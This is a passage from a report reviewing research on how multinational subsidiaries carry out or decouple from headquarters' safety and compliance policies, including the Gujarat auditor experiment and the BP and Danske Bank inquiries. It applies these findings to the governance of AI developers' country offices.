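Dependence fits control theory well, because a unit that needs its parent's money has more to lose by annoying it. Trust and identification fit legitimacy theory, since they should affect what staff do even when nobody is checking. A result that supports the whole model therefore does not favour either theory. The ceremonial pattern is harder to explain with control theory, at least in its simplest form, because the compliance condition predicts only whether an office complies, not what its staff think of the rule.

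The study also had 3,772 respondents but only ten countries on which to base its conclusions about host-country institutions, and those countries differ in many ways at once. A single survey cannot establish whether trust in the parent or adoption of its practices came first. Staff who trust the parent may be readier to adopt its practices, but a practice that worked well may also have led them to trust the parent.

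Quality management is probably easier to internalise than a safety standard, because a factory that adopts it can see its scrap rate fall within months, while the benefits of a safety review are not visible.

### Rivals, sister units and values

*Heterogeneous Implementation of CSR in an MNE* (Jacqueminet, 2016) examines how subsidiaries of a European energy and environmental services company with more than 200,000 employees implemented corporate social responsibility (CSR) policies. The research grew out of Anne Jacqueminet's earlier work as a CSR consultant, when she noticed that some units never really accepted the policies that headquarters wrote. She surveyed over 400 senior managers of the company's subsidiaries in 2012, 2013 and 2014, and added interviews and archival records. The data cover up to 101 subsidiaries in 30 countries and 25 practices concerning biodiversity, gender equality,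 and occupational health and safety. Part of the evidence is therefore about how units treat a safety policy from headquarters.

Durand and Jacqueminet (2015), in *Peer Conformity, Attention, and Heterogeneous Implementation of Practices in MNEs*, used these data to study attention, the notice, time and effort a subsidiary gives to someone's demands. Subsidiaries that paid more attention implemented the practices more fully. When a subsidiary's local rivals followed the norms of social responsibility, its managers attended more to local stakeholders and less to headquarters. When its sister units followed them, its managers attended more to both local stakeholders and headquarters.

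The result for local rivals is a little surprising, because it implies that a country where every company takes safety seriously may not be the easiest place for headquarters to get its own safety policy carried out. Suppose all the AI companies in a country start publishing tests of how their chatbots treat children, because the local press cares about the issue. A developer's office there may well put its effort into matching those tests, and put less into following headquarters' rule on reporting customers who ask about attacks on computer networks, which no local rival mentions.

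The result for sister units supports the airline model's advice to show every office which others have completed their reviews, though for different reasons. Durand and Jacqueminet thought that units partly imitate what seems legitimate and partly respond to competition, both from rivals outside the company and from sister units inside it. Their evidence fits a manager who thinks good offices do reviews equally as well as one who fears looking worse than the Madrid office when headquarters next allocates funding.

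Jacqueminet (2020), in *Practice implementation within a multidivisional firm*, expected a unit to carry out a practice more fully when headquarters pressed harder, when sister units had already done so, and when the practice agreed with the unit's own values. Her regressions suggested that pressure from headquarters and the example of sister units had an influence only where the unit saw the practice as highly consistent with its values. She told Bocconi University, where she worked, that "putting pressure on sub-units to implement a practice is not enough".

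This favours legitimacy theory. In the compliance condition, pressure from headquarters raises the expected sanction, which should influence offices that dislike a rule as much as those that like it, if not more, because the latter would comply anyway.

This evidence may not count against control theory, because the pressure from headquarters may have been far weaker than the theory requires. Headquarters was pressing for biodiversity and gender equality, and few companies dismiss a subsidiary's director for a weak biodiversity plan. A developer that threatened to dismiss any manager who launched a product before its review might get compliance even from offices with very different values, though the compliance would probably be ceremonial.

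Offices also change their behaviour over time. Jacqueminet's three annual surveys indicated that units more often alternated between conformity and decoupling than stayed in either state. Units kept up a practice when both their country and their industry took it for granted, and lasting decoupling was mainly due to a poor fit between the practice and the unit's values. *Ups and Downs*, which also follows implementation over time, reports that endorsement of a practice in the unit's surroundings matters more than authorisation by the parent. Units also judge for themselves whether a practice is strategically important and compatible with their values. Implementation tends to rise when the two judgements agree and can fall when they conflict.

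This matters for AI developers because many of their policies are new. Companies have had occupational safety rules for generations, and most countries expect factories to have them. Very few countries have a settled expectation about when a chatbot may be sold to schools. Jacqueminet's evidence suggests that an office in such a country could follow a policy on these sales carefully one year and neglect it the next, so an audit's findings would depend on when it took place.

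Some changes of behaviour are deliberate. *The dynamic response process to conflicting institutional demands* describes subsidiaries that chose one response to conflicting demands while knowing that they would later have to replace it. An office might promise the education ministry a September launch to keep talks going, while expecting to ask in August for a delay. A researcher who called in July would wrongly record the office as ready to bypass the review.

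### Deceiving headquarters and muddling through

*Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Donal Crilly, Maurizio Zollo and Morten Hansen, 2012) compared multinationals that faced the same pressure to behave responsibly, and found two ways in which they came to separate their policies from their practice. The finding challenges outsiders' tendency to assume that somebody is lying when an office's practice departs from the policy.

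In one case, managers knew much more about their conduct than outsiders did, and deliberately used that advantage when it suited their interests. In the other, stakeholders wanted incompatible things and managers disagreed about what was required, so different parts of the company did different things and an unplanned gap emerged between policy and practice. Jacqueminet concludes that decoupling need not be a calculated deception by headquarters, because managers have discretion at every level of a company.

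The first route is almost exactly an agency problem, and control theory's remedy is to reduce the manager's advantage in information. The second is closer to institutional duality. More inspection would help much less there, because the staff are not hiding anything and may believe they are following the policy.

Suppose headquarters requires a review for every "high-risk" customer. A sales manager is faking compliance if he knows that a customer plans to screen asylum claims but describes the project as a translation service. In another office, the lawyer might use the European legal definition of "high-risk" while the sales team thinks it refers to weapons, and each might leave the asylum project to the other. Both offices would leave the same gap in headquarters' records, but headquarters needs to investigate only the first and give the second a definition with examples.

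*The adaptation of social responsibility reporting within a multi-national corporation*, a doctoral thesis on one company, divides subsidiaries in a similar way. It distinguishes intentional from unintentional decoupling and adds two kinds of adaptation, proactive and ceremonial. A second researcher's use of the unintentional category is some evidence that such decoupling is real, although subsidiary staff have an obvious motive to tell an interviewer that the gap was an accident.

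### One safety policy in different plants

Two studies deal directly with workplace safety, the closest of these subjects to an AI safety standard. In 1995, Maddy Janssens, Jeanne Brett and Frank Smith published a study of a single corporate safety policy at one multinational's plants in the United States, France and Argentina. They found that the influences leading workers to believe their plant gave priority to safety differed between countries, and they connected the differences with national culture. A policy that works at home because workers see their managers as concerned for them may therefore not work the same way abroad, even if every plant receives the same manual.

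Three countries are too few to establish that culture was the cause, because the plants could also have differed in their unions, labour laws and past accidents. The result still counts against the common practice of testing a policy at headquarters and then exporting it. It is more consistent with legitimacy theory, which expects the meaning of a rule to depend on local beliefs, than with a formula that uses the same six quantities in every country.

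Differences between teams at the same site can also matter. In a 2005 study of 401 work groups in 36 manufacturing plants, Dov Zohar and Gil Luria measured safety climate, the workers' shared view of how much priority safety actually gets, for both the plant and the group. Groups in plants with a good safety climate generally had a good one too, and the plant's climate affected how safely people worked only through the climate in their own group.

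Groups in the same plant still differed noticeably. Zohar and Luria attributed this to supervisors, who have to decide what to do when a safety procedure slows production. Groups were more alike in plants where procedures were more formal and in plants where workers agreed more about what management wanted. These effects were smaller than the general tendency of groups to follow their plant.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the supervisor has real authority over what the rule means in practice when there is an order to finish. In a country office, a sales team leader whose customer wants access by Friday might be in that position. Two team leaders in the same Seoul office could treat headquarters' rule quite differently, and a survey of country managers alone would record one answer for both.

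Formal procedures reduced the differences between groups, as control theory would predict. The size of the effects suggests that more detailed procedures alone would have limited benefit. Headquarters would also have to persuade supervisors that it wants its safety policies followed even when they conflict with sales.

### A fixed core with local choice around it

Headquarters can also decide in advance which parts of a practice a unit may change. Ansari, Reinecke and Spaan (2014), in *How are practices made to vary*, examined an aerospace multinational that did this with its quality programme, Achieving Competitive Excellence. They described three methods the company used to keep the core of the programme intact while its sites adapted the rest.

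The company set levels of achievement and certified each site as it reached them, so a new site did not have to do everything at once. It specified which elements were mandatory and which each site could decide for itself. If the programme fitted a site badly because of something peculiar to that site, the site could adjust it. If the cause affected the whole system, the company dealt with the problem centrally. Ansari and colleagues concluded that a practice may spread because its designers build in room for it to vary.

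An AI developer could use much of this. Headquarters might require every office to hold a pre-release review, have someone outside the sales team run it, and wait for the result before releasing. Each office could choose the languages, local experts and examples of misuse. An office that found the standard test questions made no sense in Korean would rewrite them, and headquarters would change the tests for everyone if six offices reported that they missed the same kind of fraud.

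The certified levels transfer less well to AI developers. A factory halfway to the top level of a quality programme makes somewhat more defective parts than it should and can improve next year, but a laboratory that only partly meets the standard for protecting model weights may have them stolen in the meantime. Graded levels would suit a policy such as staff training, but a laboratory should fully meet the security standard before it receives the weights.

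A single case study cannot establish that this design caused the programme to spread, since the company may have pushed the programme hard in other ways. There is some evidence from other multinationals that adapting a practice can make it harder to transfer across borders, perhaps because staff have to learn each new version. The case supports both theories, because local choice makes complying easier, in line with control theory, and staff who can change part of a rule may also think it fairer.

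### The managers who have to carry out the practice

Most of these studies treat a subsidiary as one actor, but *Practice adoption in MNCS* (Kunisch, Leicht-Deobald and colleagues, 2026) examines individual managers. It covers 130 cases in a European multinational in which headquarters had required a practice and a subsidiary manager had to introduce it. It focuses on the relationship between matching departments, such as finance at headquarters and finance in a subsidiary, because neither headquarters nor a subsidiary is a single body.

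One study measured managers' core self-evaluation, a personality trait that combines self-esteem, belief in one's own ability, a sense of control over events, and emotional stability. Managers who scored higher tended to adopt the practices more fully. Formal coordination through rules could weaken this link, while informal contact and greater distance between headquarters and the subsidiary could strengthen it.

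A confident manager therefore seems to make the most difference where headquarters is far away and has few formal rules. A new country office of an AI developer fits that description fairly well, and on this evidence the choice of its first managing director could affect how the office treats central policies more than a similar appointment in California would.

Kunisch and colleagues also found that implementation and internalisation have different causes. The manager's personality and formal rules each affected implementation, largely independently. Internalisation depended more on how the manager's personality combined with circumstances, including informal contact with headquarters, the type of practice and distance from headquarters. Formal rules can get an office to adopt a practice, but staff come to value it through a manager who believes in it and has a good relationship with the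 people who designed it. This is close to Ouchi's distinction between bureaucratic and clan control, and it gives each theory some support, though for different outcomes.

A developer probably does not want compliance with its rule on access to model weights to depend on whether the local director has high self-esteem. For such a rule, it is an advantage that formal coordination tends to suppress the effect of personality. Confident managers might also be unusually good at getting round rules they disagree with. The study does not show whether they are, because it measured how fully managers adopted the practices headquarters asked for.

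### What managers' answers can hide

Much of this evidence is self-reported. A manager who rates how fully her subsidiary has carried out a policy is rating her own work, often in a survey that her headquarters has approved. Even if the researchers promise confidentiality, she may not believe them. She has the most reason to exaggerate when her office has bypassed a rule undetected, and those cases matter most here.

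A country manager may also answer honestly and be wrong, because she does not see what her engineers do with their accounts, and Zohar and Luria's work suggests that her teams will differ. Kostova and Roth partly avoided this problem by also asking ordinary employees, who have less reason to protect the office's reputation and more direct knowledge of daily practice. Employees would still know little about a bypass that involved only two or three people.

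When the same person rates both the cause and the effect, the two ratings can agree for reasons unrelated to the policy. Jacqueminet's finding about values, the result that most favours legitimacy theory, is one of the easiest for self-reports to distort in this way. A manager who has neglected the biodiversity programme may justify this to herself and the researcher by saying that the programme never really suited her subsidiary. Such answers would produce a link between values and implementation even if values had no influence.

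Surveys probably put control theory at a disadvantage in another way. People readily say that they follow a rule because they agree with it or because good companies follow it, but few will write that they fear losing a bonus or that they broke the rule because nobody was looking. A manager may not even recognise these as her reasons. To find out whether money and detection matter, a researcher has to observe how people behave when pay or the chance of being caught changes.

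Rating scales have a further weakness when a policy is meant to prevent rare disasters. If a laboratory follows the rule on access to model weights 99 times out of 100, its director could truthfully choose the highest point on a seven-point scale. The laboratory would then rank among the best in the company, even if an engineer copied the weights to her own server on the hundredth occasion. An average is a sensible measure of quality management, where each lapse does roughly the same harm, but for weight security the worst single lapse matters far more than how well the laboratory usually complies.

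An AI developer could check its managers' answers more easily than an energy company can, because its servers record who used which model and when, at least while the model runs on its own computers. A researcher with access to those logs could ask each office how often it obtained approval before giving a customer early access, then compare the answers with the logs. If the Dublin office reported 95 per cent and the logs showed 94, the researcher would have some reason to trust its managers on matters the logs don't record. If another office reported 95 per cent and the logs showed 60, the next step would be to ask its staff what they thought the rule required, because the gap could come from dishonesty or confusion.

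## Experiments on monitoring, distance and trust

Even honest survey answers would not show whether supervision makes offices comply, because headquarters chooses which offices to supervise. If it sends auditors where it suspects trouble, the most heavily audited offices will have the worst records, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that audits cause misconduct. If executives prefer to visit well-run offices, supervision will look more useful than it is.

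An experimenter avoids this problem by choosing at random whom to supervise. A natural experiment works similarly, because an outside event changes supervision at some sites for reasons unrelated to how staff there behave.

### When headquarters gets closer

In 2006 US Airways began to fly directly between Philadelphia and Portland, Oregon, saving passengers two hours over the previous route through Denver. Managers at a company's Philadelphia headquarters could now visit its Portland plant more easily, although nothing at the plant had changed.

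Heese and Pérez Cavazos (2020), in *When the Boss Comes to Town*, estimated how visits from headquarters affect misconduct. They could not observe the visits, so they used changes in travel time instead. As they explained in SF Magazine, they calculated the journey from headquarters to each of 423,599 facilities for every year from 2000 to 2017 and looked for flights that became at least two hours shorter one way. They compared a Portland plant whose headquarters were in Philadelphia with the same company's facilities elsewhere, to account for changes across the company, and with Portland facilities whose headquarters were not in Philadelphia, to account for changes across Portland.

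Heese and Pérez Cavazos measured misconduct using penalties issued by more than 44 American federal agencies. Workplace safety and health accounted for 73.5 per cent of the violations, and environmental breaches for 59.2 per cent of the total value of penalties. Only 10,556 facilities had a recorded violation in those 18 years. Among these, they estimated that a shorter journey reduced violations by 2 per cent and penalties by 23.4 per cent.

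The researchers inferred from the difference that managers concentrate on the most expensive violations, which in the compliance condition are those with a large L, the company's own loss. An AI developer's executives would therefore probably ask a laboratory about the security of its model weights, since a theft could ruin the company, but might never ask about a chatbot that gives bad advice in a language few journalists read.

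The reductions in misconduct were concentrated in companies with weaker control systems, so strong controls may substitute for visits. The arrival of broadband weakened the effect of visits but did not eliminate it. But at companies under strong pressure to perform, easier visits led to more misconduct. Visiting executives can ask about sales as well as safety, and local managers who fear for their jobs may then cut corners.

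*Manager visits heighten workers' motivation, productivity* (2024), a newspaper article, describes an experiment at a Latin American bank in which sales of credit cards, insurance and other products rose in the days before a divisional manager's visit and for weeks afterwards. The researchers thought that higher motivation, not necessarily the sense of being watched, could explain the rise. A visiting executive can presumably motivate staff to sell more AI subscriptions too, including to customers they ought to investigate first.

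The airline evidence has two main weaknesses. The data include only violations that an agency found, so managers from headquarters might have taught a plant to hide problems as well as to fix them. An easier journey may also lead headquarters to spend more on a plant, and new equipment could reduce violations without any change in supervision.

Kalnins and Lafontaine (2013) examined distance more directly in *Too Far Away*, using data on more than 1.7 million Texas businesses that collected sales tax. Businesses further from their owner's headquarters tended to close sooner. Estimates in the paper's online appendix appear to mean that the risk of closure rose by roughly a quarter for each tenfold increase in distance. Among hotels, revenue per room fell when the owner's headquarters moved further away or a more distant owner bought the hotel.

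Kalnins and Lafontaine argued that distance caused these losses by making it harder for owners to monitor their hotels and know local conditions. If distant staff work less hard because nobody is watching, the owner needs more inspections, but an owner who sets the wrong prices because he doesn't know the town needs to listen to his staff or let them decide. The figures measure commercial success, not obedience, so a distant hotel could lose money while following every instruction from headquarters.

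An AI developer's foreign office is usually much further away than anything in these comparisons, and it operates under different laws and perhaps in a different language. Heese and Pérez Cavazos wrote in SF Magazine that they expected their principle to hold anywhere in the world. That is plausible, but their airline data covered only American routes.

### Auditors who answer to the plant

The strongest experimental evidence comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 its more polluting factories have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollution. Under the rules, dishonest auditors can lose their certificates, and an audit firm can keep the same client only for a limited time.

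Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that these safeguards achieved little. Plants in the existing system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the estimated cost of a proper one, so some auditors were probably inventing their figures. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 93 per cent of plants within the legal limit. When independent engineers repeated the measurements, 59 per cent of their readings exceeded it. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously close to the limit, with 73 per cent between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers' readings.

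Working with the state's pollution regulator, the four economists took 473 plants and chose about half at random for a new system with several changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditor's readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
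- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' received 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. These plants had the most to fear from honest reports because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for large violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants.

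Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. When the economists compared each firm's reports under the two systems, they found that the same firm reported more truthfully when the plant was not paying it. This ruled out the possibility that the new system had simply attracted more honest firms.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they could not measure how much each contributed, although other evidence suggested that the accuracy bonus helped. They argued that the parts depended on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, repeating some measurements would achieve little, because auditors known for leniency would still win business. Higher pay alone would not stop a plant from offering a bribe.

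### The compliance officer again

A compliance officer who answers to her country manager is in much the same position as an auditor under Gujarat's old system. The experiment strengthens the case for having headquarters set her pay, and suggests that headquarters should also choose which office she works in and have reviewers elsewhere repeat a random fifth of her assessments. If she wrote ten false assessments in a year, there would be about an 89 per cent chance that the reviewers repeated at least one of them.

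The accuracy bonus is harder to copy. In Gujarat it rewarded auditors for agreeing with a second measurement, whether or not the plant was polluting. If a developer paid its officers for each breach they found, it would encourage false alarms, while paying them for a year without breaches would discourage reporting. Paying for agreement with a second reviewer avoids both problems, as long as that reviewer is competent and has not seen the first assessment.

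Independent pay and repeated checks would not help if the office never submitted the project for assessment. About three in ten plants in the Gujarat experiment filed no audit in a given year, and the new system did not significantly change that share. Some had closed or claimed to be exempt, while others took the risk of not filing. A sales team that keeps a surveillance contract out of the review system would likewise avoid even an honest compliance officer. To find such contracts, headquarters would have to compare its list of reviews with its invoices.

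The experiment does not show whether a more independent officer would hear less office gossip, since the auditors spent only about three days a year at a plant and staff confided little in them anyway. Gujarat also had a regulator that wanted to know about pollution and did not profit from the factories' sales. An AI developer's headquarters receives the revenue from the contract its compliance officer is questioning. If headquarters does not want to hear bad news, paying her directly will only shift her dependence from the country manager to someone else with an interest in the sale.

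### When control costs goodwill

A laboratory game published in 2006 by the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld seems to point the other way. One player, the agent, received 120 points and decided how many to give up. The other, the principal, received two points for each one the agent gave up. Before the agent decided, the principal could set a minimum or leave the choice free. A purely selfish agent would give nothing without a minimum and exactly the minimum with one, so a principal who expected selfishness should always set one.

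When the minimum was ten points, agents gave about 23 on average if principals left them free and 17.5 if principals imposed the minimum. When the minimum was five, the averages were about 25 and 12. With a minimum of twenty, the extra points that selfish agents had to give roughly made up for the points lost because other agents gave less. Many agents who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom.

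The size of this effect is doubtful. *Hidden Costs of Control*, a replication with 364 students, repeated the versions with the two lower minimums three times, and its results largely conflicted with the original. The students contributed less under control, but the reductions were mostly small. They also answered Falk and Kosfeld's questionnaire about motivation in imaginary jobs, and their answers did not match how they had just played. People may therefore exaggerate how much control would discourage them, another reason to be cautious about surveys of supervision.

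There is also some evidence that surveillance can encourage cheating. *Monitoring your employees at work may actually make them slack off* (Mellor, 2022) describes an experiment in which people told to expect electronic surveillance were more likely to cheat on a series of tasks than people who were not warned. If this holds in a workplace, a developer could increase breaches by announcing surveillance that staff expect to have no consequences.

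These findings are compatible with those from Gujarat because they concern different behaviour. In Falk and Kosfeld's game, the computer enforced the minimum, so no agent could break the rule, and the study measured how much people gave beyond it. The Gujarat auditors were required to report the truth, and many lied. Checks can therefore reduce lying and still discourage extra effort, sometimes in the same person. Under such checks, a country office might stop launching products early but also stop telling reviewers about worries that nobody had asked about.

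For a rule such as the protection of model weights, headquarters should accept some loss of goodwill, because one breach may be irreversible. It can reduce that loss by checking every office in the same way. In the laboratory game, a principal chose to control a particular agent, who could reasonably take it personally. If a computer picks every fifth file from every office, including headquarters itself, a check does not imply that anyone is under suspicion. Tyler's findings about fair procedure suggest that staff would resent such a system less, though neither experiment tested this.

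However, random checks are worse than targeted ones at finding the most serious offenders. In a related experiment published in 2018, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan doubled the rate at which Gujarat's regulator inspected some plants and required it to choose the extra inspections at random. Compliance improved only slightly. They attributed this to poor targeting, because the regulator's inspectors already had a good idea of where the worst polluters were. A developer could use random checks to keep its local officers honest and let experienced investigators choose which offices to examine more closely.

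### Pollution readings and safety reviews

The evidence transfers best to AI rules that a second person can check against a record. Engineers who measure the same chimney twice can expect roughly the same number, but two evaluators judging whether a model would help a hacker may disagree because the question is difficult. If a developer treated every disagreement as dishonesty, its evaluators would soon learn to copy one another.

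| Duty of a regional unit | What a second person could check | Closest evidence | What more checking would probably do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protect model weights | Access logs against approvals | Gujarat audits | Reduce breaches, if staff outside the laboratory hold the logs |
| Wait for a review before release | Launch dates against approval dates | Airline routes | Reduce early launches, unless the same visitors press for sales |
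| Assess a customer's plans | The file against a second reviewer's interviews | Gujarat audits, more loosely | Make files more honest, without necessarily improving judgement |
| Look for dangers that headquarters has not listed | Very little | Falk and Kosfeld's game | Bring little benefit and perhaps reduce effort |

Capability thresholds fall between the first and last rows. If an overseas laboratory's test scores repeatedly came out just below the level that requires stronger safeguards, headquarters would have the same reason for suspicion as the economists had in Gujarat. The scores might still be correct, so headquarters would need another team to repeat the tests before accusing anyone.

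The evidence is weakest on disasters. Heese and Pérez Cavazos could estimate an effect because they had 21,268 violations to study, whereas a developer may never have a theft of weights, or may have one that destroys the company. The developer would have to study the steps meant to prevent theft and assume they work. The violations data also mainly cover workplace safety and the environment, so they are weak evidence about false accounts, which staff can conceal more easily than an unguarded machine. Most of the violations were of laws that government agencies enforce, while many AI safety policies are the company's own promises.

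Nobody appears to have published an experiment on supervision in an AI developer's regional units. Few developers have enough offices to compare one group with another, but they do have enough contracts. For each new government customer, a developer could decide at random whether the local officer's assessment goes to the country manager or straight to headquarters, and have outside reviewers repeat a sample of the assessments from each group. Every officer would work under both arrangements, as some of the Gujarat audit firms did, and the developer could learn within a year or two whether the reporting line changes what officers write.

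## Investigations of safety and compliance failures in other industries

Researchers cannot cause disasters to study them, so most evidence about disasters comes from inquiries held afterwards. Investigators can read emails and interview staff at length, so they see daily practice much more closely than a survey would allow, but only in places where something went wrong. Three inquiries are especially useful here because their findings differ: those into BP's refineries in the United States, Danske Bank's branch in Estonia and Toyota's operations in North America.

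A unit that fails to carry out a central policy may be unwilling, meaning it could follow the policy but chooses not to, or unable, because it lacks the staff, equipment, money or knowledge. In other failures the unit is unheard, meaning its staff know about a danger but the people with the power to deal with it are elsewhere and don't listen, or listen too late. The table shows each case for an AI developer that requires its country offices to assess high-risk customers.

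| | What happens in the office | What headquarters may wrongly conclude | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unwilling | The sales team knows that a customer plans to track protesters and leaves this out of the file | The customer is safe | Independent checks, sanctions, less reward for the sale |
| Unable | Two people have 200 files to assess and know nothing about policing | The office is defiant | More staff, training, fewer competing demands |
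| Unheard | An employee reports that an approved customer is misusing the model and waits months for an answer | Nobody abroad has noticed a problem | Local power to suspend the customer, and a named person who must reply |

A mistaken diagnosis can make things worse. Heavier sanctions may change how an unwilling office behaves, but an unable office that fears sanctions will probably start inventing its assessments. The compliance condition does not cover an unheard office, since such an office may be following every rule it has.

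### BP's American refineries

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit when a distillation tower flooded with hydrocarbons and came under too much pressure. A geyser of fuel shot out of a vent stack, and the series of explosions that followed killed 15 workers and injured 180 other people, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion*. All the deaths occurred in and around work trailers, some of which were only 121 feet from the release, according to the board's *CSB Issues Preliminary Findings in BP Texas City Refinery Accident* (2005).

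BP's own investigators emphasised that staff had not followed established procedures when they overfilled the tower (EHS Today, 2005). That explanation makes the operators sound unwilling to comply. But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), an independent federal agency, blamed "organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels of the BP Corporation".

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes a workplace that encouraged people to depart from procedures. The written procedures did not reflect how operators actually worked, and the instructions for starting the unit were incomplete. Instruments malfunctioned, too few people were on duty, and they were tired. The refinery also had a process for reviewing changes, including where to place trailers, before making them, but did not apply it properly.

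The board traced some of these conditions to large budget cuts in 1999 and 2000, further cuts in 2005, and decisions by refining and corporate managers that affected staffing and training. A 2002 study had warned of a major accident at the site, but a lack of investment afterward compromised safety. The key risks listed for 2005 included "Texas City kills someone", so people inside the company had seen the danger before the explosion.

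The board had also urged BP to commission an outside review of its safety culture. BP appointed an eleven-member panel led by James Baker, a former US Secretary of State. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel, visited all five of BP's American refineries, interviewed staff, sent in technical consultants and surveyed the workforce. It concentrated on process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions, rather than personal safety, which covers accidents such as falls.

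BP had internal process-safety standards, but the panel found that all five refineries were late in complying with some of them. The lapses concerned equipment inspections, critical alarms, emergency shut-down devices and the investigation of near misses. The panel described several ways in which the company had weakened the link between the standard and the refinery:

- Headquarters gave refinery managers wide discretion without telling them clearly what it expected on process safety, and many managers did not stay long.
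- It also ordered so many well-meant initiatives that refinery staff could not keep up with them. Some operators and maintenance workers were already doing a great deal of overtime.
- Auditors checked mainly whether the required systems existed and met the law. They found some of the same faults repeatedly, which suggests that nobody had dealt with the causes.
- Executives judged process safety largely by injury rates, which were improving. Falls are far more common than explosions, so the figures said very little about the risk of an explosion.

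Reports also lost detail as they moved up the company, so the figures that formally reached the head of the refining and marketing business no longer showed each refinery separately. The same could easily happen at an AI developer. If nine offices each completed 98 of 100 required reviews and a smaller tenth office completed 4 of 20, the company's overall rate would still be just over 96 per cent.

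BP's refineries differed in how freely staff could raise problems. The environment was very open and trusting at Cherry Point, in Washington State, and generally good at Carson, in California. BP had not established such an environment at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting, although Texas City and Whiting seemed to be improving. These differences fit the surveys of multinational subsidiaries, in which units of one company treat the same policy differently. But the panel also found serious departures from safe practice at every refinery, including Cherry Point. An open environment may have helped staff report faults, but it did not give them the resources to correct those faults.

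The two inquiries differ on budget pressure. The panel found that BP had not always provided enough resources, but it lacked the information to conclude whether the company had ever deliberately withheld money to save costs. It was told not to assign blame or look for the causes of the explosion, and finding causes was the Chemical Safety Board's job. The board's account is therefore better evidence about Texas City, and the panel's is better evidence about BP's American refineries in general. BP paid for the panel, but the board's chairman called its work independent and credible in *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board*.

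On this evidence, the refineries were mainly unable to do what the standards required, and headquarters was a large part of the reason. They were also somewhat unwilling, since the panel saw complacency about serious risks at each site. Punishing operators would not have helped much with inspections that refineries lacked the people or money to carry out.

The lesson for AI developers is that a fall in one kind of safety problem doesn't show that their safety policies are working overall. For example, complaints about a chatbot's offensive replies could fall in every country even if an overseas laboratory had never checked who could copy the model weights.

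### Danske Bank's Estonian branch

In February 2007 Danske Bank, the largest bank in Denmark, completed its purchase of a Finnish bank with a subsidiary in Estonia. The subsidiary, which became a branch in 2008, had long served customers who lived outside the country, many of them in Russia. Danske's board later hired the law firm Bruun & Hjejle to investigate the branch. The firm's *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank's Estonian branch* (2018) describes about 10,000 non-resident customers and roughly EUR 200 billion that passed through their accounts between 2007 and 2015.

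That figure is the total flow, and the investigators gave no estimate of how much of it came from crime. By September 2018 they had examined about 6,200 customers, starting with those who showed the most signs of risk, and judged the vast majority suspicious. They expected a large part of the payments to be suspicious as well.

Danske's head office in Copenhagen had procedures against money laundering and systems to monitor customers and payments. It planned to move its Baltic banks onto those systems, but dropped the plan in August 2008 because it would cost too much and take up too much capacity. The Estonian branch therefore kept its own systems, and many of its documents were in Estonian or Russian. Account managers checked transactions by hand, and each had so many customers that internal auditors later called effective monitoring "in fact impossible". The branch's anti-money-laundering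 staff were not independent of the business they were supposed to check.

Headquarters could see very little for itself, so it relied on what the branch told it. Warnings arrived from outside for years.

| Date | Warning | What Danske did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2007 | Russia's central bank described doubtful transactions worth "billions of rubles monthly" | Told the Danish regulator that Estonian inspectors had found nothing material |
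| August 2007 | The Estonian regulator criticised the branch's checks on non-resident customers | The branch said it had taken corrective steps, including closing 597 accounts |
| February 2012 | The Danish regulator passed on serious concerns from its Estonian counterpart | Replied, using the branch's information, that it was confident in the controls |
| June 2013 | A bank that cleared the branch's dollar payments wanted to stop because of money-laundering concerns | Began a review of the business and never properly completed it |
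| December 2013 | An employee of the branch accused it of knowingly dealing with criminals | Sent auditors from outside the branch, who confirmed some of the claims |

In September 2007, the branch sent headquarters an English summary of the inspection that included the criticisms. Headquarters had reassured the Danish regulator more than three weeks earlier. Bruun & Hjejle regarded 2007 as the first real opportunity that the bank missed.

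The bank's internal auditors were usually reassuring as well. In November 2012 they gave the branch's money-laundering controls the highest of four ratings and made no recommendations. The 2014 inspection that changed minds at headquarters used auditors from outside the branch. They made a difference for much the same reason as the independent auditors in Gujarat, although a whistleblower had told them where to look.

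Branch managers also shaped what others read. In April 2013 they met the head of the Estonian regulator's board and wrote the minutes, including a sentence in which the regulator accepted the bank's internal rules. The regulator added that the branch's appetite for risk looked above average for Estonia. Headquarters sent the minutes to the Danish regulator and, in the law firm's view, relied on them too much. That October, an internal memorandum proposed a way for customers' unknown clients to move money out of Russia. An earlier draft had warned that criminals might use it to launder money, but a member of the branch's management had the warning removed.

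The branch had a strong reason to keep these non-resident customers, who accounted for 99 per cent of its profits before credit losses in 2013. According to Danske Bank, they brought in about DKK 1.5 billion over nine years, less than 0.4 per cent of the roughly DKK 410 billion brought in by the whole bank. Losing them would have removed nearly all of the branch's profit but had little effect on the bank as a whole, so C in the compliance condition was very large for the branch and very small for the bank.

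The branch's managers were therefore most plausibly unwilling to comply, though the inquiry did not prove it. Bruun & Hjejle's investigators linked 42 employees and agents to suspicious activity, and the bank reported eight former employees to the police, but the investigators could not determine how far anyone had colluded with customers. Ordinary account managers were at least partly unable to comply, because nobody could monitor so many customers by hand. The whistleblower was not fully heard, since the bank sent auditors but never properly investigated the allegations. A single label for the whole branch would hide these differences, and a sanction appropriate for the managers would have been unfair to some of their staff.

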